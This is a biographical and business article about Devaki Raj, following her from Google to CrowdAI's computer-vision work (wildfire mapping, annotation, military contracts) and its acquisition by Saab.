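# Devaki Raj: from Google to founding CrowdAI and joining Saab

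## Education, Google and the building of CrowdAI

Devaki Raj is an American statistician and entrepreneur. In 2016 she co-founded CrowdAI, a San Francisco company that made computer-vision software, and she ran it as chief executive until 2023, when the US subsidiary of the Swedish defense company Saab bought it and hired her. She had come to the business from Google, where she worked for about four years after taking a master's degree at Oxford. (CrowdAI has nothing to do with crowdAI, a Swiss platform for machine-learning contests.)

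Computer vision software finds or classifies things in images and video. Most of it learns from examples that people have annotated, which means marking what is in each picture. An annotation might be one word for the whole image, a rectangle around each car (a "bounding box"), or a label for every pixel. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, then predicts the annotation for the same picture. The training software measures how far the prediction is from the person's annotation and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of pictures, the network can usually handle new ones, provided they resemble the ones it learned from.

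The network learns what a parking lot looks like from annotations, and in 2016 people still made most of them. In *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) surveyed how researchers used crowdsourcing, which means giving small tasks to large numbers of people over the internet, and called it an inexpensive method. But Russakovsky, Li and Li, in *Best of both worlds*, had judged hand annotation of objects "quite expensive" even with crowds, and the best automatic detectors they knew of could accurately find only a few objects per image. Satellite companies had the same problem. DigitalGlobe, which sold satellite images and later joined Maxar, admitted in Maxar's *Harnessing crowds of humans to train machines* that mapmakers still extracted features such as roads and buildings mainly by hand or with partial help from software.

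### Oxford and Google

The fullest account of Raj's early life comes from the Henry David Thoreau Foundation, which included her in its scholars program for environmental education. She graduated from Lexington High School in Massachusetts in 2007, then earned a B.A. in Biological Sciences (2010) and an M.Sc. in Applied Statistics (2012) at Oxford. A later Federal News Network profile described both degrees as statistics, leaving out the biology, which seems to have mattered to her. Her father is a geneticist. At Oxford she was president of the university's Scientific Society and worked with the Jane Goodall Institute to teach environmental science to children. While at Google, she told the foundation that she still wanted to use large data sets to study how the environment affects health, and that she was perhaps taking a roundabout way there.

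The foundation interviewed her while she was at Google, so its profile is better evidence about her work there than later short biographies, written when she had a company to promote. She was an analyst and statistician on Google Maps, where she worked on a product to make businesses around the world more accessible through better maps. She also worked on battery life in Android, Google's phone operating system, and on projects at Google[x] Life Sciences, a health-research group in the company's experimental laboratory. On the side, she helped the team that made grants to nonprofits in science education and chaired a festival at Google to encourage women and minorities to enter technical fields.

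Raj testified in September 2023 at a Senate hearing on how the government buys AI. The printed record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), shows that Senator Gary Peters introduced her as a former data scientist in Google's "maps and android sector." Federal News Network used nearly the same words. This description seems to condense the foundation's list by combining her main job in Maps with the Android project and omitting the life sciences.

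Dead Startups' *CrowdAI*, an entry in an online archive of start-ups, places Raj in Google's energy division, citing *Inc.* magazine and Wikipedia. Energy doesn't appear in the foundation's profile or Peters's introduction. She may have moved to that division after the foundation spoke to her, but that is a guess, and it is safer to say she worked on Maps.

The dates are approximate too. In an August 2016 interview, Y Combinator's *CrowdAI Builds Smarter Image Recognition*, Raj said she had been at Google for the past four years, so she presumably joined soon after her master's. VentureBeat's *Computer vision development platform CrowdAI raises $6.25M* (April 2021) has her leaving five years earlier. None of these accounts gives a month for either event, or describes her working at Google on computer vision or satellite imagery, although Google Maps contains a great deal of the latter. Raj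 gave a more general explanation for CrowdAI, saying that she and a colleague had seen how Google used data about the world for machine learning, and how much of that data still needed annotation.

### The annotation service

The colleague was Pablo Garcia, who according to VentureBeat built data pipelines for AdWords, Google's advertising system. When the two began asking around about annotation, someone at Google introduced them to Nicolas Borensztein, who had founded an advertising company called Ember and sold it to Adaptive Media. Ember had needed machine learning to make digital advertising more efficient, and its biggest obstacle was a lack of the right training data.

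The three founders took CrowdAI through the summer 2016 program at Y Combinator, a California accelerator that invests small sums in a large group of start-ups twice a year. Built In's *5 NYC startups that came out of Y Combinator’s Summer ‘16 Demo* (2016) counted 92 companies pitching to investors that August. Y Combinator had published its interview with the founders a few days earlier. The interview is the best source for what CrowdAI first sold, but Y Combinator was presenting a company it had invested in, during the week that company needed other investors, and every number comes from the founders.

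CrowdAI sold annotation. A customer sent a large batch of images or video, and CrowdAI's software made a first pass, recognizing what it could. Human annotators then reviewed the remainder, and the customer got back a structured data set describing what was in each picture, which it could use to train its own model. Raj said the software did about 95% of the annotation process and that CrowdAI could do the job 60% cheaper than customers could do it themselves. As an example of the alternative, Borensztein cited a company they had talked to that employed 600 people to draw bounding boxes, label pixels and judge sentiment.

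It is unclear whether the 95% refers to labor or to objects in the pictures. Suppose a job would cost a customer $100 in-house and CrowdAI would charge $40. If people still did 5% of the labor at the same rates, wages would be $5, leaving $35 for computing, engineers and profit. But if the software handled 95% of the objects, people would be left with the blurred and half-hidden ones, which take them longest, and the margin would be thinner. Raj also gave no error rate, so a buyer could not tell from the interview how often the software was wrong about the pictures that no person looked at.

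Others had the same idea at the same time. Scale's founders, interviewed by Y Combinator (2016) a few weeks earlier, expected eventually to automate 90% of requests and leave the gray areas to people. *Lean Crowdsourcing*, a 2017 paper, shows how to combine human and machine labeling with some control over mistakes. The method collects human labels for an image a few at a time, each time estimating how likely the answer is to be wrong, given the workers' skill and the image's difficulty. It counts a vision model's prediction as another label. If one worker clicks where the model predicted, that may be enough to avoid paying for more labels. CrowdAI must have had some rule for deciding which work to pass to people, but the founders did not describe it.

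The founders described their customers as satellite, drone and self-driving car companies but did not name any. Dead Startups, citing TechCrunch, lists the self-driving company Cruise Automation, the online school Udacity and the satellite operator Planet Labs as early customers. This list fits the founders' description, but it is second-hand.

Raj's long-term plan in 2016 was "a service that annotates the world." CrowdAI would train its own algorithms on customers' data, better algorithms would leave less work for people, and lower costs would presumably bring in more customers and more data. But the better the plan worked, the less reason many customers would have to buy annotations. If CrowdAI already had a model that could find damaged roofs, an insurer could buy the results instead of training data.

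According to Inknowvation, a directory of small research firms, CrowdAI ran its own models on satellite and aerial images to identify buildings, roads, ships and vegetation, and sold the results as data feeds about changes on the ground. The Henry David Thoreau Foundation, in an update to its profile, listed road mapping and roof-type detection among the uses, and insurers, telecoms and ride-hailing companies as the market.

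The best-documented commercial job from this period followed Hurricane Michael, which struck Florida in 2018. *AI in the Sky*, Salian's article for the chipmaker Nvidia, describes the work. CrowdAI belonged to Nvidia's start-up program. The telecoms provider WOW! wanted to know which parts of Panama City had suffered most. Without software, its crews would have had to drive around and wait for customers to call. CrowdAI used its models to grade building damage in government satellite images of the city, and WOW! sent its crews to the worst places first. The article doesn't report how often the grades were right or how much time WOW! saved.

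It is hard to train machine learning models on disasters because there are few of them and they happen in very different places. A damage model has to recognize houses in both South Carolina and Sumatra. Jigar Doshi, who led machine learning at CrowdAI, told Salian that the field had matured enough to need far fewer before-and-after pictures than it once had. CrowdAI still combined machine learning with human review to produce its data set of buildings damaged by the tornadoes that hit Tennessee in March 2020.

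### The no-code platform

On April 8, 2021, CrowdAI launched a no-code platform. Customers could now train and run their own models without programming. "Our business model isn’t about selling already-trained models — quite the opposite," Raj told VentureBeat.

According to VentureBeat, CrowdAI already had an earlier version of the platform for developers and data scientists with AI experience, and the new release extended it to everyone else. Raj has tended to date the no-code idea earlier. In 2023 she told the Senate committee that CrowdAI had been developing no-code tools since 2016. At that time, customers bought finished data sets. They wrote no code, but anyone who trained a model on the data still needed to know how.

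CrowdAI set out the steps on its website. Raj gave the example of a natural gas utility with thermal video of thousands of miles of pipeline. She said leaks are easy to see on such video, but there is far too much of it for people to watch.

The utility's staff would first gather the footage into one searchable library. They would then cut it into short clips or small image tiles, which are quicker to label and easier for a neural network to process. Next, people who know what a leak looks like would mark it on the screen. This annotation had been the entire business in 2016 but was now one stage of several. The platform could also import labels made elsewhere or manage a scattered team of labelers. The software would then "enrich" the labeled images by resizing and transforming them. Flipping an image of a leak, for example, doesn't change what it shows, so one annotation can serve as several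 training examples.

CrowdAI described training as a one-click process. The user chose between classification (is there a leak in this frame?), detection (roughly where is it?) and segmentation (exactly which pixels show it?), and could watch the model's progress during training. The finished model could run inside CrowdAI's platform, on the customer's own cloud servers, or on a small computer near the camera.

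Carahsoft's *Use Code-free Computer Vision to Unlock Insight from Imagery*, a page from a company that resells software to government, adds an evaluation stage between training and use. The World Economic Forum's *CrowdAI*, a short company profile, describes customers monitoring a model's performance over time. Monitoring matters because of domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. A leak detector trained on summer footage may do badly in January, when the ground is colder, and its users won't know unless they keep checking its results.

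In *We're bringing a new AI approach to the enterprise*, Raj (2021) argued for selling this rather than a service because businesses differ so much. They use different cameras, each with its quirks, and two teams in the same company may disagree about whether a scratch is a major or minor defect. A general model has no information about which team is using it, so Raj wanted to give the tools to the people closest to the problem and let them teach the model their own standard. She wrote that many customers already saw the value of computer vision but had become frustrated trying to adapt free or off-the-shelf models.

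This is a good argument against one general model for everybody. It is a weaker argument against a service, because CrowdAI's engineers could have sat down with each quality-control team and built the model for them. The main objection to a service is its cost, since it needs more skilled people for every new customer, whereas CrowdAI could license the same software repeatedly. VentureBeat made the related point that specialists were scarce among customers, and cited a 2020 O'Reilly survey in which slightly more than one-sixth of respondents named difficulty in hiring experts as a barrier to using AI. That is a real market, although most respondents did not name this barrier.

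The platform had drawbacks. Customers had to do the labeling themselves, which companies had paid CrowdAI to do for them in 2016. The enrichment stage reduced the amount of labeling but did not eliminate it. CrowdAI's plan to use each customer's data to improve its algorithms for the next customer also made less sense when each model was meant to follow one factory's definition of a bad scratch.

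CrowdAI continued to do much of the work itself. At the launch it offered customers both the software and help deciding whether and how to use AI. A year later, in a post about its commercial projects, CrowdAI (2022) described building a custom model for a client that was losing track of its cans. The model counted the cans as they moved from the pallet onto the production line, so the client could see at which stage they went missing. CrowdAI also worked with a roofing manufacturer that made solar modules to find five types of defect in electroluminescent images, in which an electric current makes the cells glow and damaged areas show up dark. That project gave the manufacturer ideas for four more. Other clients used CrowdAI to assess insured properties and to spot millimeter-size defects in medical devices. The post includes no client names or accuracy figures, so it is evidence of the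 range of the work but provides little evidence of how well the models performed.

### Customers, money and staff

By 2021 CrowdAI's commercial clients were mainly in property insurance, finance and technology, according to VentureBeat, and it also had government customers. The company said its customer base had tripled in a year, but it did not disclose the starting number, according to SiliconANGLE's *Computer vision startup CrowdAI launches with $10M Series A funding* (2021). The increase could therefore have been small, such as from five customers to fifteen. CrowdAI offered a free web version and a paid subscription for larger organizations, but released no user figures for either.

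The launch came with a $6.25 million Series A (a start-up's first large round of venture capital). VentureBeat and Threshold, the venture capital firm that led the round, both gave that figure. A SiliconANGLE headline wrongly put the round at about $10 million, but the article itself gives $6.25 million and says the round brought CrowdAI's total funding to just over $10 million. The mix-up probably came from the wording of the company's own announcement. As Pell relayed it in *Next-gen customized vision AI platform launches*, CrowdAI had raised over $10 million to support the platform, "most recently" through the Series A.

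Besides Threshold, the investors were Susa Ventures, SV Angel, AME Cloud and Y Combinator. Subtracting the round from the total leaves roughly $4 million raised in CrowdAI's first five years. Staff numbers are poorly documented, but Built In SF's *CrowdAI*, an undated profile on a jobs site, lists 49 employees. *Forbes* put Raj on its 30 Under 30 list for science in 2019, *Inc.* included her among its 100 female founders in 2021, and the research firm Gartner named CrowdAI a "Cool Vendor" in 2022.

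Four million dollars is not much to pay engineers and annotators for five years, even at a small company, so CrowdAI must have relied heavily on revenue from customers. From 2018 onward, its customers included the US military.

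## Government and defense work at CrowdAI

Accounts differ on when CrowdAI began working for the government. When Peters introduced Raj at the 2023 hearing, he said the company had been a government contractor since 2019. According to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Raj said later in the hearing that CrowdAI had first worked with the government in 2017 and had started on wildfires in 2018. CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022), a set of slides, says that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's AI office from 2018 to 2022, hired the company in 2018, and describes CrowdAI as the JAIC's first AI vendor. But CrowdAI said in a separate announcement that its JAIC work began in 2019, as did PropertyCasualty360 (2019), an insurance trade publication.

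Most of these dates fit together if CrowdAI signed with the JAIC late in 2018 and did most of the early work in 2019. The 2017 date is harder to explain because Raj named no agency or contract for it. She may have meant early talks or a trial.

### Wildfire maps

The best account of the wildfire project is *FireNet* (Doshi, Garcia et al., 2019), a technical paper that CrowdAI staff, including Raj, wrote with two people from the JAIC and one from the California Air National Guard. It first describes how the Guard mapped fires by hand. When the state fire agency, CAL FIRE, asked for help, the Guard flew an MQ-9, a large drone that the military also arms with missiles, and pointed its infrared camera at the fire's edge, which smoke usually hides from an ordinary camera. Analysts watched the video and traced the edge by clicking on a digital map, taking care not to mistake a road, a flare or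 a body of water for fire. Mapping a single section of the perimeter could take hours.

Forest fires can travel 7 to 10 miles an hour, according to the paper, so a map that takes hours to draw may be badly wrong by the time anyone uses it. The JAIC wrote in September 2019 that crews often received new maps only once or twice a day, and that the maps were often at least eight hours old when they arrived.

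CrowdAI's model, FireNet, automated the tracing. It processes the video frame by frame and marks the pixels that show burning or burnt ground. CrowdAI had contractors annotate about 400,000 frames from fires around the US, roughly a quarter of which contained active fire. Experts from CAL FIRE and the Guard helped define what counted as fire and checked the annotations.

The model had to be fast as well as accurate. The first version ran at only 5 frames a second on the team's test hardware, and they needed at least 15. Shrinking the network raised the speed to 22 frames a second but made the model noticeably less accurate. The team recovered most of the loss by feeding the model its own outputs from one, three and five frames earlier, which helps because a fire barely changes from one frame to the next. The final version ran at 20 frames a second.

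To measure accuracy, the team used a score called F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of real targets that a model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model needs both high precision and high recall to score well. Out of 100, the slow original scored 94, the cut-down network 86, and the cut-down network with its own earlier answers 92. A score of 92 could mean 92% on both measures, or 100% recall with about 85% precision, but the paper doesn't report them separately. It also doesn't state whether the test clips came from fires absent from the training data. If the same fires appeared in both, the score would overstate how well FireNet could handle a new one.

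In *Written Testimony of Devaki Raj*, submitted for the 2023 hearing, Raj recalled that CrowdAI's early models did extremely well in the forests of northern California, where fires were common and the government had supplied video. They had trouble when a drone carrying a different sensor, which CrowdAI had not known about, arrived over a new fire in a suburb.

Both changes were domain shifts. A neural network learns whatever patterns in its training pictures go with the right answer, including accidental ones. In forest video from one camera, perhaps almost any large bright patch was fire. A second camera may show the same temperature as brighter or darker, and a suburb has many streets and roofs that hold the day's heat. Roads could already mislead human analysts. This explanation is plausible, but Raj did not describe the model's errors or say how far its accuracy fell.

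CrowdAI had to retrain the model, but it had expected this and had written retraining into the contract. Without that clause, the Guard might have needed to negotiate an extension during a fire, and Raj warned that such delays could be fatal. The clause presumably suited CrowdAI too, because it made the model a continuing service instead of a single sale.

According to Raj, the project increased map production from one a day to an update every 30 minutes, which was better than the JAIC had hoped for. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center is Developing Tech that Could Revolutionize Disaster Response* (2019) put the usual rate at one map a day, and Wildfire Today quoted an official from the same article who expected to raise that to about one an hour. No fire agency seems to have published a measurement that would confirm Raj's 30-minute figure.

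FireNet was one part of a longer process that CrowdAI described in its 2022 slides. The drone sent video to an operations center at March Air Reserve Base, where other software matched each frame to a location on the ground. FireNet marked the fire, another program stitched the detections into one map, and the Guard's 163rd Attack Wing passed the map to CAL FIRE. Congress took disaster response away from the JAIC in 2020 and the project's sponsor changed, but CrowdAI reported that the Guard and CAL FIRE used FireNet continuously through the 2021 fire season.

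In September 2023 Raj hoped that within six months CrowdAI and its partners would have a faster, fully automated system that sent maps in real time from the drone's sensor to users' phones. She told the committee that this "will be reality before next fire season." But CrowdAI (2023) had already called FireNet "real-time" and "in use today" in slides from that June. Both accounts could be true, since the model had been able to keep up with live video in 2019, while the finished map went out only every half hour.

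It is unclear whether CrowdAI kept the promise. Smith's *Guard Employs AI to Battle Wildfires, Improve Disaster Response*, apparently written in spring 2024, describes a similar system called Project Theia, which uses AI to turn video from the Guard's aircraft into constantly updated overlays on a digital map. An officer in the 163rd Attack Wing, which had used FireNet, called the new technology "fully automated," but officials expected Theia to be fully operational only by the end of the year. Smith mentions neither CrowdAI nor Saab. In the U.S. Army's *National Guard employs AI to battle wildfires, improve disaster response*, a caption credits an image from the demonstration video to the 518th Software Engineering Squadron. So the Guard was close to real-time maps in 2024, somewhat later than Raj had promised, and someone other than CrowdAI may have built the system.

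### Airstrips and airfields

Raj also told the committee about a failure, a tool CrowdAI had built to find the remote airstrips that drug traffickers use in South America. It looked for long, straight dirt paths cleared of vegetation. Raj testified that it found 100% of the airstrips but also flagged a great many dirt roads, which were everywhere in the region. She called this "fundamentally detrimental to intelligence analysis."

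She gave no counts, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a region has 20 airstrips, and the tool flags all 20 along with 180 stretches of road. Its recall is 20 out of 20, or 100%, but its precision is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Its F1 score would be about 18%, and an analyst would have to reject nine stretches of road for every airstrip.

A tool can do this badly and still be good at recognizing roads. If the invented region has 18,000 stretches of dirt road, the tool has correctly ruled out 99% of them, but airstrips are so rare that the remaining 1% far outnumber them. CrowdAI could make the tool stricter, but it would probably then miss some airstrips. If it flagged only 40 places and 15 were airstrips, precision would rise to about 38%, but five of the traffickers' airstrips would go undetected.

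Whether 10% precision is useful depends on how the analysts would otherwise search. A list of 200 places might save them work if they had to search the whole region by eye, but it would mostly add work if they already knew roughly where to look from radar tracks and informants. Raj's verdict suggests that her customer was closer to the second case.

She did not name the customer. It may have been US Southern Command, which is responsible for military operations in most of Latin America, because CrowdAI announced an Air Force award to help the command find illicit airfields and assess disaster damage. Under the award, the command's own analysts would help create the models on CrowdAI's platform, which seems sensible because people who know the region are more likely to notice that a description of an airstrip also fits a road.

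In early 2023 CrowdAI released a tool for monitoring military airfields. It used few-shot learning, which means learning to recognize something new from very few examples. Raj said that some aircraft needed only a single image or even a line drawing, and that the tool could cover every air force in the world. She did not say which version of few-shot learning CrowdAI used. In one common version, a developer first trains a neural network on many other pictures, until it can turn pictures of similar objects into similar lists of numbers. To add a new type of aircraft, the developer supplies one picture of it, and the software compares its list with the list for each parked plane.

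This is attractive because few people have thousands of annotated pictures of a rare North Korean plane. But it also makes each example matter more, and CrowdAI had taken its aircraft specifications from the internet. A few wrong labels do little harm in a training set of thousands, whereas if the only drawing of an aircraft shows the wrong variant, the software may repeat the mistake at every airfield it monitors. Raj said her staff were experts in AI and not in "the complexities of Russian, North Korean, and Chinese militaries," so CrowdAI's government partner had to check the material. She gave no accuracy figures for the tool.

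### Subcontracts and direct awards

Raj told the committee that one of the fastest ways for a startup to get government work was as a subcontractor. A large firm that already holds a contract (the prime contractor) hires the startup to do part of the job, but the startup has to explain its technology to a company that might copy it. "It is a risk we take in order to get the work," Raj wrote, without accusing any particular firm.

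She preferred a direct award through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which funds small firms in phases. Broadly, the first phase tests whether an idea is feasible and the second pays to develop it. Agencies can then make later awards to the same firm without a new competition, and the program protects the firm's intellectual property. Govly's *Definitive SBIR Phase II Contract Awarded to Xtelligent Inc for Advanced Research* shows that the Air Force was still awarding SBIR contracts in April 2026. But the process could be slow, which is hard for a small company that has to keep paying engineers while it waits. Raj said some contracts took most of a year to award, even after an agency had chosen CrowdAI and committed the money.

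CrowdAI won several of these awards. One series began with a 2018 pitch competition, where CrowdAI proposed using computer vision to inspect Air Force buildings, which engineers were surveying by hand. According to CrowdAI, a Phase I award in 2019 paid for a test on satellite images, and the results led to a Phase II award to develop the idea. In 2020 CrowdAI announced another Phase I award, from the Air Force and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, to help analysts who had more imagery than they could examine. The Southern Command project skipped Phase I.

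Neither these announcements nor CrowdAI's accounts of the JAIC work include a dollar value. One Phase II award from 2020 was for $2.5 million, a large sum compared with the roughly $4 million CrowdAI had raised from investors before its 2021 round.

Raj told the committee that after CrowdAI won a contract, the longest delay before work could start was often the wait for government data. With the JAIC, CrowdAI also had to work out licenses for the model's architecture, the model itself and the government's data. Ownership is hard to settle because a trained model combines the company's design with what the model learned from the customer's images.

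### Project Maven and the dispute over military AI

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that applied computer vision to drone video. According to Lawfare, it began when a Pentagon official paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. There is no sign that the startup was CrowdAI. The demonstration impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who approved Maven in April 2017. The program then recruited other startups, as well as Google and Microsoft.

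CrowdAI worked on Maven as a subcontractor. In *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, Poulson (2022) went through contract records and found CrowdAI on a list of more than 20 firms working under the prime contractor, ECS Federal, on a Maven contract code-named KUBERA. The list also included Microsoft, Palantir and CrowdAI's old competitor Scale. Work under the contract included facial recognition by Clarifai, processing captured enemy materials, and developing algorithms for high-altitude images. Poulson does not say what CrowdAI did or how much its subcontract was worth. The high-altitude imagery work would have suited CrowdAI best, but that is a guess.

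In *Statement of Devaki Raj* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, Raj confirmed in general terms that CrowdAI had worked on "notable efforts" under Maven, the JAIC and Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that tests drones and AI in the Middle East. She praised how Task Force 59 bought technology but did not describe CrowdAI's work for it, and no contract record seems to describe that work either.

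By 2026 Maven had grown into a Palantir targeting system that US forces used in the war on Iran.

People had objected to Maven almost from the start. In 2018, about two years after Raj left Google, Google workers published a letter opposing the company's part in it. They argued that Google should not help the government with "military surveillance -- and potentially lethal outcomes," according to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022). Several employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Nolan (2026) adds that the protest made Google wary of any project for the US defense industry.

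The Intercept (2019) reported that Google's venture fund, Gradient Ventures, backed startups doing military and police work, including one that analyzed drone data for the Army. Some Google employees said this seemed to get around the company's promise to vet such projects carefully. CrowdAI did not name the fund among its investors, but the concern applies to startups in general. A company with 49 employees is less likely than Google to face employee protests, and it gets less outside attention.

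CrowdAI publicized its work on fires, damaged buildings and drug trafficking, which is much easier to defend than targeting, but the technology is similar. A model that outlines fire in MQ-9 video and one that outlines vehicles might differ mainly in their training data. A supporter of this work could reply that the military will watch the video anyway, and that better software might help analysts make fewer mistakes. Whether it does depends on how well the military tests the software. CrowdAI's airstrip tool had perfect recall and was still a hindrance, and the kind of false detection that wastes an analyst's morning could contribute to someone's death if it happened in a different program. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that military AI has few safeguards and that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its testing of major weapons systems.

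Neither Raj nor CrowdAI appears to have answered the objection in public. Raj came closest in the December 2023 statement, which she wrote as a Saab executive. She argued that AI would "never fully replace humans" in defense but could speed up decisions and perhaps save "the life of a warfighter." The Google workers had been more concerned about the people the drones watch and might help kill.

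## The sale to Saab and Raj's role there

On September 7, 2023, Saab announced that it had bought CrowdAI. Saab makes fighter jets, submarines, radars and missiles, and had about 19,000 employees at the time, while CrowdAI had once listed 49.

Saab presented the purchase as a way to add AI to its existing products. It praised CrowdAI's no-code platform and its work for the US military, intelligence agencies and Fortune 500 corporations. Erik Smith, who ran Saab's US business, said the deal brought "a new capability as well as deeply rooted relationships with new customers," and that CrowdAI's staff would help add AI to Saab's products. CrowdAI's office was in San Francisco, and the work would move mainly to San Diego. Saab did not say how many employees would move.

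### The price

The announcement gave no price, and neither did Military Embedded Systems' *Saab enhances AI/ML portfolio with CrowdAI acquisition* (2023), published the next day. Saab's *Annual & Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) describes the price only as "a minor consideration."

Saab's accounts allow a rough estimate of what it paid for CrowdAI. In 2023 Saab spent 262 million Swedish kronor in cash on buying other businesses. Of this, 223 million went on BlueBear, a British company that makes systems for controlling swarms of drones, and 21 million on two small Swedish companies. That leaves about 18 million kronor, or $1.7 million at the year's average exchange rate. The timing also fits. Saab's *Year-End Report Q4 2023* (2024) shows that Saab paid the 21 million in the fourth quarter, when it bought the Swedish companies, so it must have paid the remaining 18 million earlier in the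 year.

This is an inference, and the true price could be higher. Saab's figure for BlueBear subtracts BlueBear's cash. If Saab treated CrowdAI the same way and CrowdAI had $1 million in cash, the price would have been about $2.7 million. The 18 million might also include another small purchase. Saab agreed to pay BlueBear's owners more if BlueBear met certain targets, but Saab's year-end accounts show no similar liability for CrowdAI. Saab may have offered Raj and her staff bonuses for staying, which companies normally record as pay.

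Even so, CrowdAI was by far the smallest of three AI deals that Saab announced within two weeks. BlueBear had 65 employees, not many more than CrowdAI had once listed, but cost more than ten times as much in cash. Saab also paid 75 million euros for a 5% stake in Helsing, a European company that makes military AI software.

CrowdAI had raised just over $10 million by 2021. If the estimate is roughly right, its investors lost most of their money. Venture investors are usually entitled to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything, so Raj may have made little from the sale. At that price, Saab was probably paying mostly for CrowdAI's team and customers. If sales of its no-code platform had been growing fast, the company would presumably have cost much more.

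Saab gave no exact closing date, but the deal must have closed by September 7. Saab's announcement that day called the purchase complete, and according to a note under an article by Raj in Federal Times, she joined the company the same day.

### Joining a large contractor

A week after the announcement, Raj told the Senate that startups may look agile but are "fragile and exposed" on government timelines. She was talking about procurement in general, but her description fits CrowdAI, which had waited months for awards it had already won and had shared its ideas with large contractors to get work. Many small firms also fail in the "valley of death," the gap between a successful trial and a steady order. In her written testimony, Raj named no CrowdAI project that had crossed this gap and become a program of record, a military program with its own continuing budget line.

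Saab offered a way around the gap because it had products in service or under contract with every branch of the US armed forces. If CrowdAI's engineers could improve one of those products, the military could get their software as part of something it was already buying. The engineers would also no longer have to worry that the next award might arrive too late to pay their salaries.

But as part of Saab, CrowdAI presumably could not win new SBIR awards, Raj's preferred way of selling to the government, because they are for small businesses. Its priorities would also depend on Saab's needs, which might not include commercial work such as counting cans for a factory.

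Raj discussed the move in June 2024 on *Ep 56. Building AI for Defense* (2024), a podcast episode from the defense software company Second Front. According to the published description, she talked about both the difficulties and the advantages of fitting a startup into a company of Saab's size, but the description gives no examples. One likely difficulty is following Raj's own advice that customers keep retraining their models as sensors and missions change. This is fairly easy with software on a web platform but harder inside a radar or an air traffic system, where engineers may have to repeat safety tests after every change.

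### The strategy office

Raj became Chief Digital and AI Officer at Saab, Inc., the US subsidiary, in a new strategy office led by Michael Brasseur. Brasseur had joined as chief strategy officer that April (Cooper, 2023, *Navy Vet Michael Brasseur Appointed Saab US VP, Chief Strategy Officer*). Before that he spent 26 years in the US Navy, where he founded Task Force 59 and was its first commander. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, confirms that he led the unit, which had 30 staff when he handed it over.

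CrowdAI had worked for Task Force 59, so Brasseur may well have known the company before Saab bought it. That would help explain the purchase, but Saab's announcement doesn't mention him.

In Saab's *What Does it Take to Operate at the Forefront of Artificial Intelligence*, Brasseur and his chief innovation officer, Rob Murray, said the office would look for technologies that might change Saab's business, such as AI, robotics and 3D printing, and help the company adapt to them. Murray had been NATO's first head of innovation. When Saab announced his appointment, it noted that he was arriving soon after the purchases of CrowdAI and BlueBear.

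Raj described her job in December 2023 as leading "digital transformation and AI initiatives across the organization." The organization seems to have been Saab, Inc. rather than the whole Saab group, since her post was in the subsidiary's strategy office. All of North America accounted for only 11% of the group's sales that year. None of Saab's announcements mentions a budget or staff size for her, so it is hard to tell whether she ran AI projects herself or advised the people who did.

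The group later appointed its own chief digital officer, Mikael Adelsberg, who started in October 2024. According to GovConExec's *Saab Appoints Mikael Adelsberg as Chief Digital Officer, Digitalization Group Head*, he came from the truck maker Traton and would begin with software and digitalization in production, innovation and development. The two titles are easy to confuse, but Adelsberg did not replace Raj. (The Pentagon office that absorbed the JAIC is also run by a Chief Digital and AI Officer, which adds to the confusion.)

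### Saab's AI projects

Raj described several Saab projects in the same December statement, including all-digital radar that Saab was developing with the Navy and Air Force in Syracuse, New York. An older radar combines the signals from many small antennas before converting them into numbers. An all-digital radar converts the signal at each antenna, so software can combine the same signals in many ways, for example to look in several directions at once. Raj said the design allowed "finer control and processing using AI."

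Saab was also trying to add computer vision to its air traffic management products. This project was the closest to CrowdAI's expertise. Saab sells digital control towers, which let controllers watch an airport through cameras. A vision model could mark each aircraft on the screen or warn of a vehicle on the runway, but Raj did not say which product she meant or what the software would do.

In Indiana, Saab was working with Purdue University, the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The work included research on "Third Wave AI," DARPA's name for systems that can adapt to new situations and explain their reasoning. It also included "self-healing autonomy," which is meant to keep an unmanned vehicle operating safely after something drastically changes how it moves. For example, if an underwater drone loses part of a fin, its usual steering commands will send it off course,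 so the software has to detect the difference and work out new commands before the drone is lost.

There is no evidence that Raj started or led any of these projects. She had been at Saab for three months, and radar development takes years. She also said the work was in New York and Indiana, while CrowdAI's operations were moving to San Diego. The air traffic project could have involved CrowdAI's people, but she said only that "we" were working on it.

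### Advice to the government

Raj appeared before the Senate committee on September 14 as CrowdAI's former chief executive, but Saab's *Shaping the Future* used her new title when it publicized the testimony. She made four recommendations. Agencies should prepare their own data for suppliers to train on, because models trained on public pictures often fail with government sensors. Contracts should pay for retraining, since agencies too often buy AI as if it were a copy of Microsoft Word. Agencies should test models before and after buying them by measuring performance and examining individual results, a lesson she had learned from her airstrip finder. Research contracts should include milestones that lead to a program of record. Raj said SBIR was making more but smaller awards, and that fewer projects were reaching regular use.

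Raj repeated most of this in a Federal Times article that November. She also argued that agencies should judge SBIR by how many projects become programs of record, not by the number of contracts or the money awarded. She called on governments to hire or contract people who could evaluate AI, and to agree on international frameworks for it.

Raj made more specific proposals at the Senate forum on December 6. She wanted military units to have more authority to buy AI themselves, as Task Force 59 had done. She also suggested blending the Pentagon's separate budgets for developing a technology and for operating it. An AI model that needs constant retraining is always in both stages, so a blended budget would let a unit fix a failing model without waiting for development money. But separate budgets help Congress see how much the military is spending on technology that doesn't work yet.

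She made two other proposals that suited her new employer especially well. One was to spread AI development beyond Silicon Valley, as she said was already happening in upstate New York and Indiana, where Saab had operations. The other was to encourage joint research with allies under revised export rules. American rules restrict sharing military technology with foreigners, who could include Saab's engineers in Sweden.

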